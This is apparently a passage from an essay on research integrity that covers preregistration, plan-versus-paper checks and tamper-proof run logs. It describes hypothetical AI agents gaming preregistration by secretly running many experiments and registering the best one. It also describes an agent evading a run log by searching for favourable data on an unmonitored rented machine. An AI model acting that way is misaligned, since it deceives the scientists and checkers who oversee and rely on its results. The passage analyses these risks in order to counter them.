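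Somebody also has to compare the plan with the paper. *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity* (2024) cites two studies of psychology papers, in which 59% and 93% of the papers departed from their registered plan at least once. Departing from a plan can be sensible if the authors say so, but often they don't. In *RegCheck* (2026), Cummins, Clarke and colleagues cite a survey in which only 34.3% of reviewers for medical journals had looked at a trial's registration in the previous two years. Their software makes the comparison much quicker by finding the matching passages in the plan and the paper.

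Registration is weakest when the work takes only minutes. A medical researcher can't easily run a secret trial before registering the official one, but an AI agent can finish a hundred experiments, register the one with the best result as its plan and run it again. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) tested whether language models let an irrelevant number influence their estimates, as people do, using 2,430 combinations of model, wording and other settings. Depending on the combination, the models showed a strong human-like effect, no effect or the reverse, so an agent could try many combinations and register one that gave the result it wanted.

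Vaccaro argues that sharing an experiment's final code lets others repeat only the path the researcher chose to report. She is replying to some economists who consider registration pointless for experiments that cost a dollar and take 30 seconds, since anyone can repeat them. She adds that the low cost makes it easier for researchers to try many versions. Both points seem right, but her remedy is to have researchers disclose how many versions they tried before registering, and she accepts that dishonest ones can lie.

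Even an honest plan specifies only one analysis. The SCORE researchers expect registration to reduce the bias towards strong results but to do little about disagreement between reasonable methods.

### Logging every run

If someone other than the worker operates the computers, they can keep a log that the worker can't edit. The checker can then count the runs and correct for their number. With 20 tests, for example, the checker can lower the threshold from 0.05 to 0.05 ÷ 20 = 0.0025, which brings the chance of any false result back to about 5%. For the leaf model, the checker can average all ten seeds instead of relying on the best one.

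According to *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026), the record should also include the candidates an agent produced, their scores and the decisions to keep or reject them. With only a list of commands and times, a checker who finds 40 runs can't easily tell whether the agent tried 40 models or fixed 39 crashes.

Whoever keeps the log must also be willing to disclose it. Chatbot Arena had the votes on every private model, but its rules let companies withhold the scores. Outsiders discovered the private models by collecting thousands of the site's comparisons. *The Leaderboard Illusion* recommends that the site publish every score permanently.

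The log covers only the computers that its keeper controls. An agent can search for a favourable dataset on a rented machine under another account, then run the winning experiment once on the monitored system. The log will be complete and accurate but show only one run. If the keeper supplies a new seed for that run, the agent can't benefit from a lucky seed, but it can still benefit from a favourable dataset. The checker has to test the model on data that the agent didn't choose to expose this.
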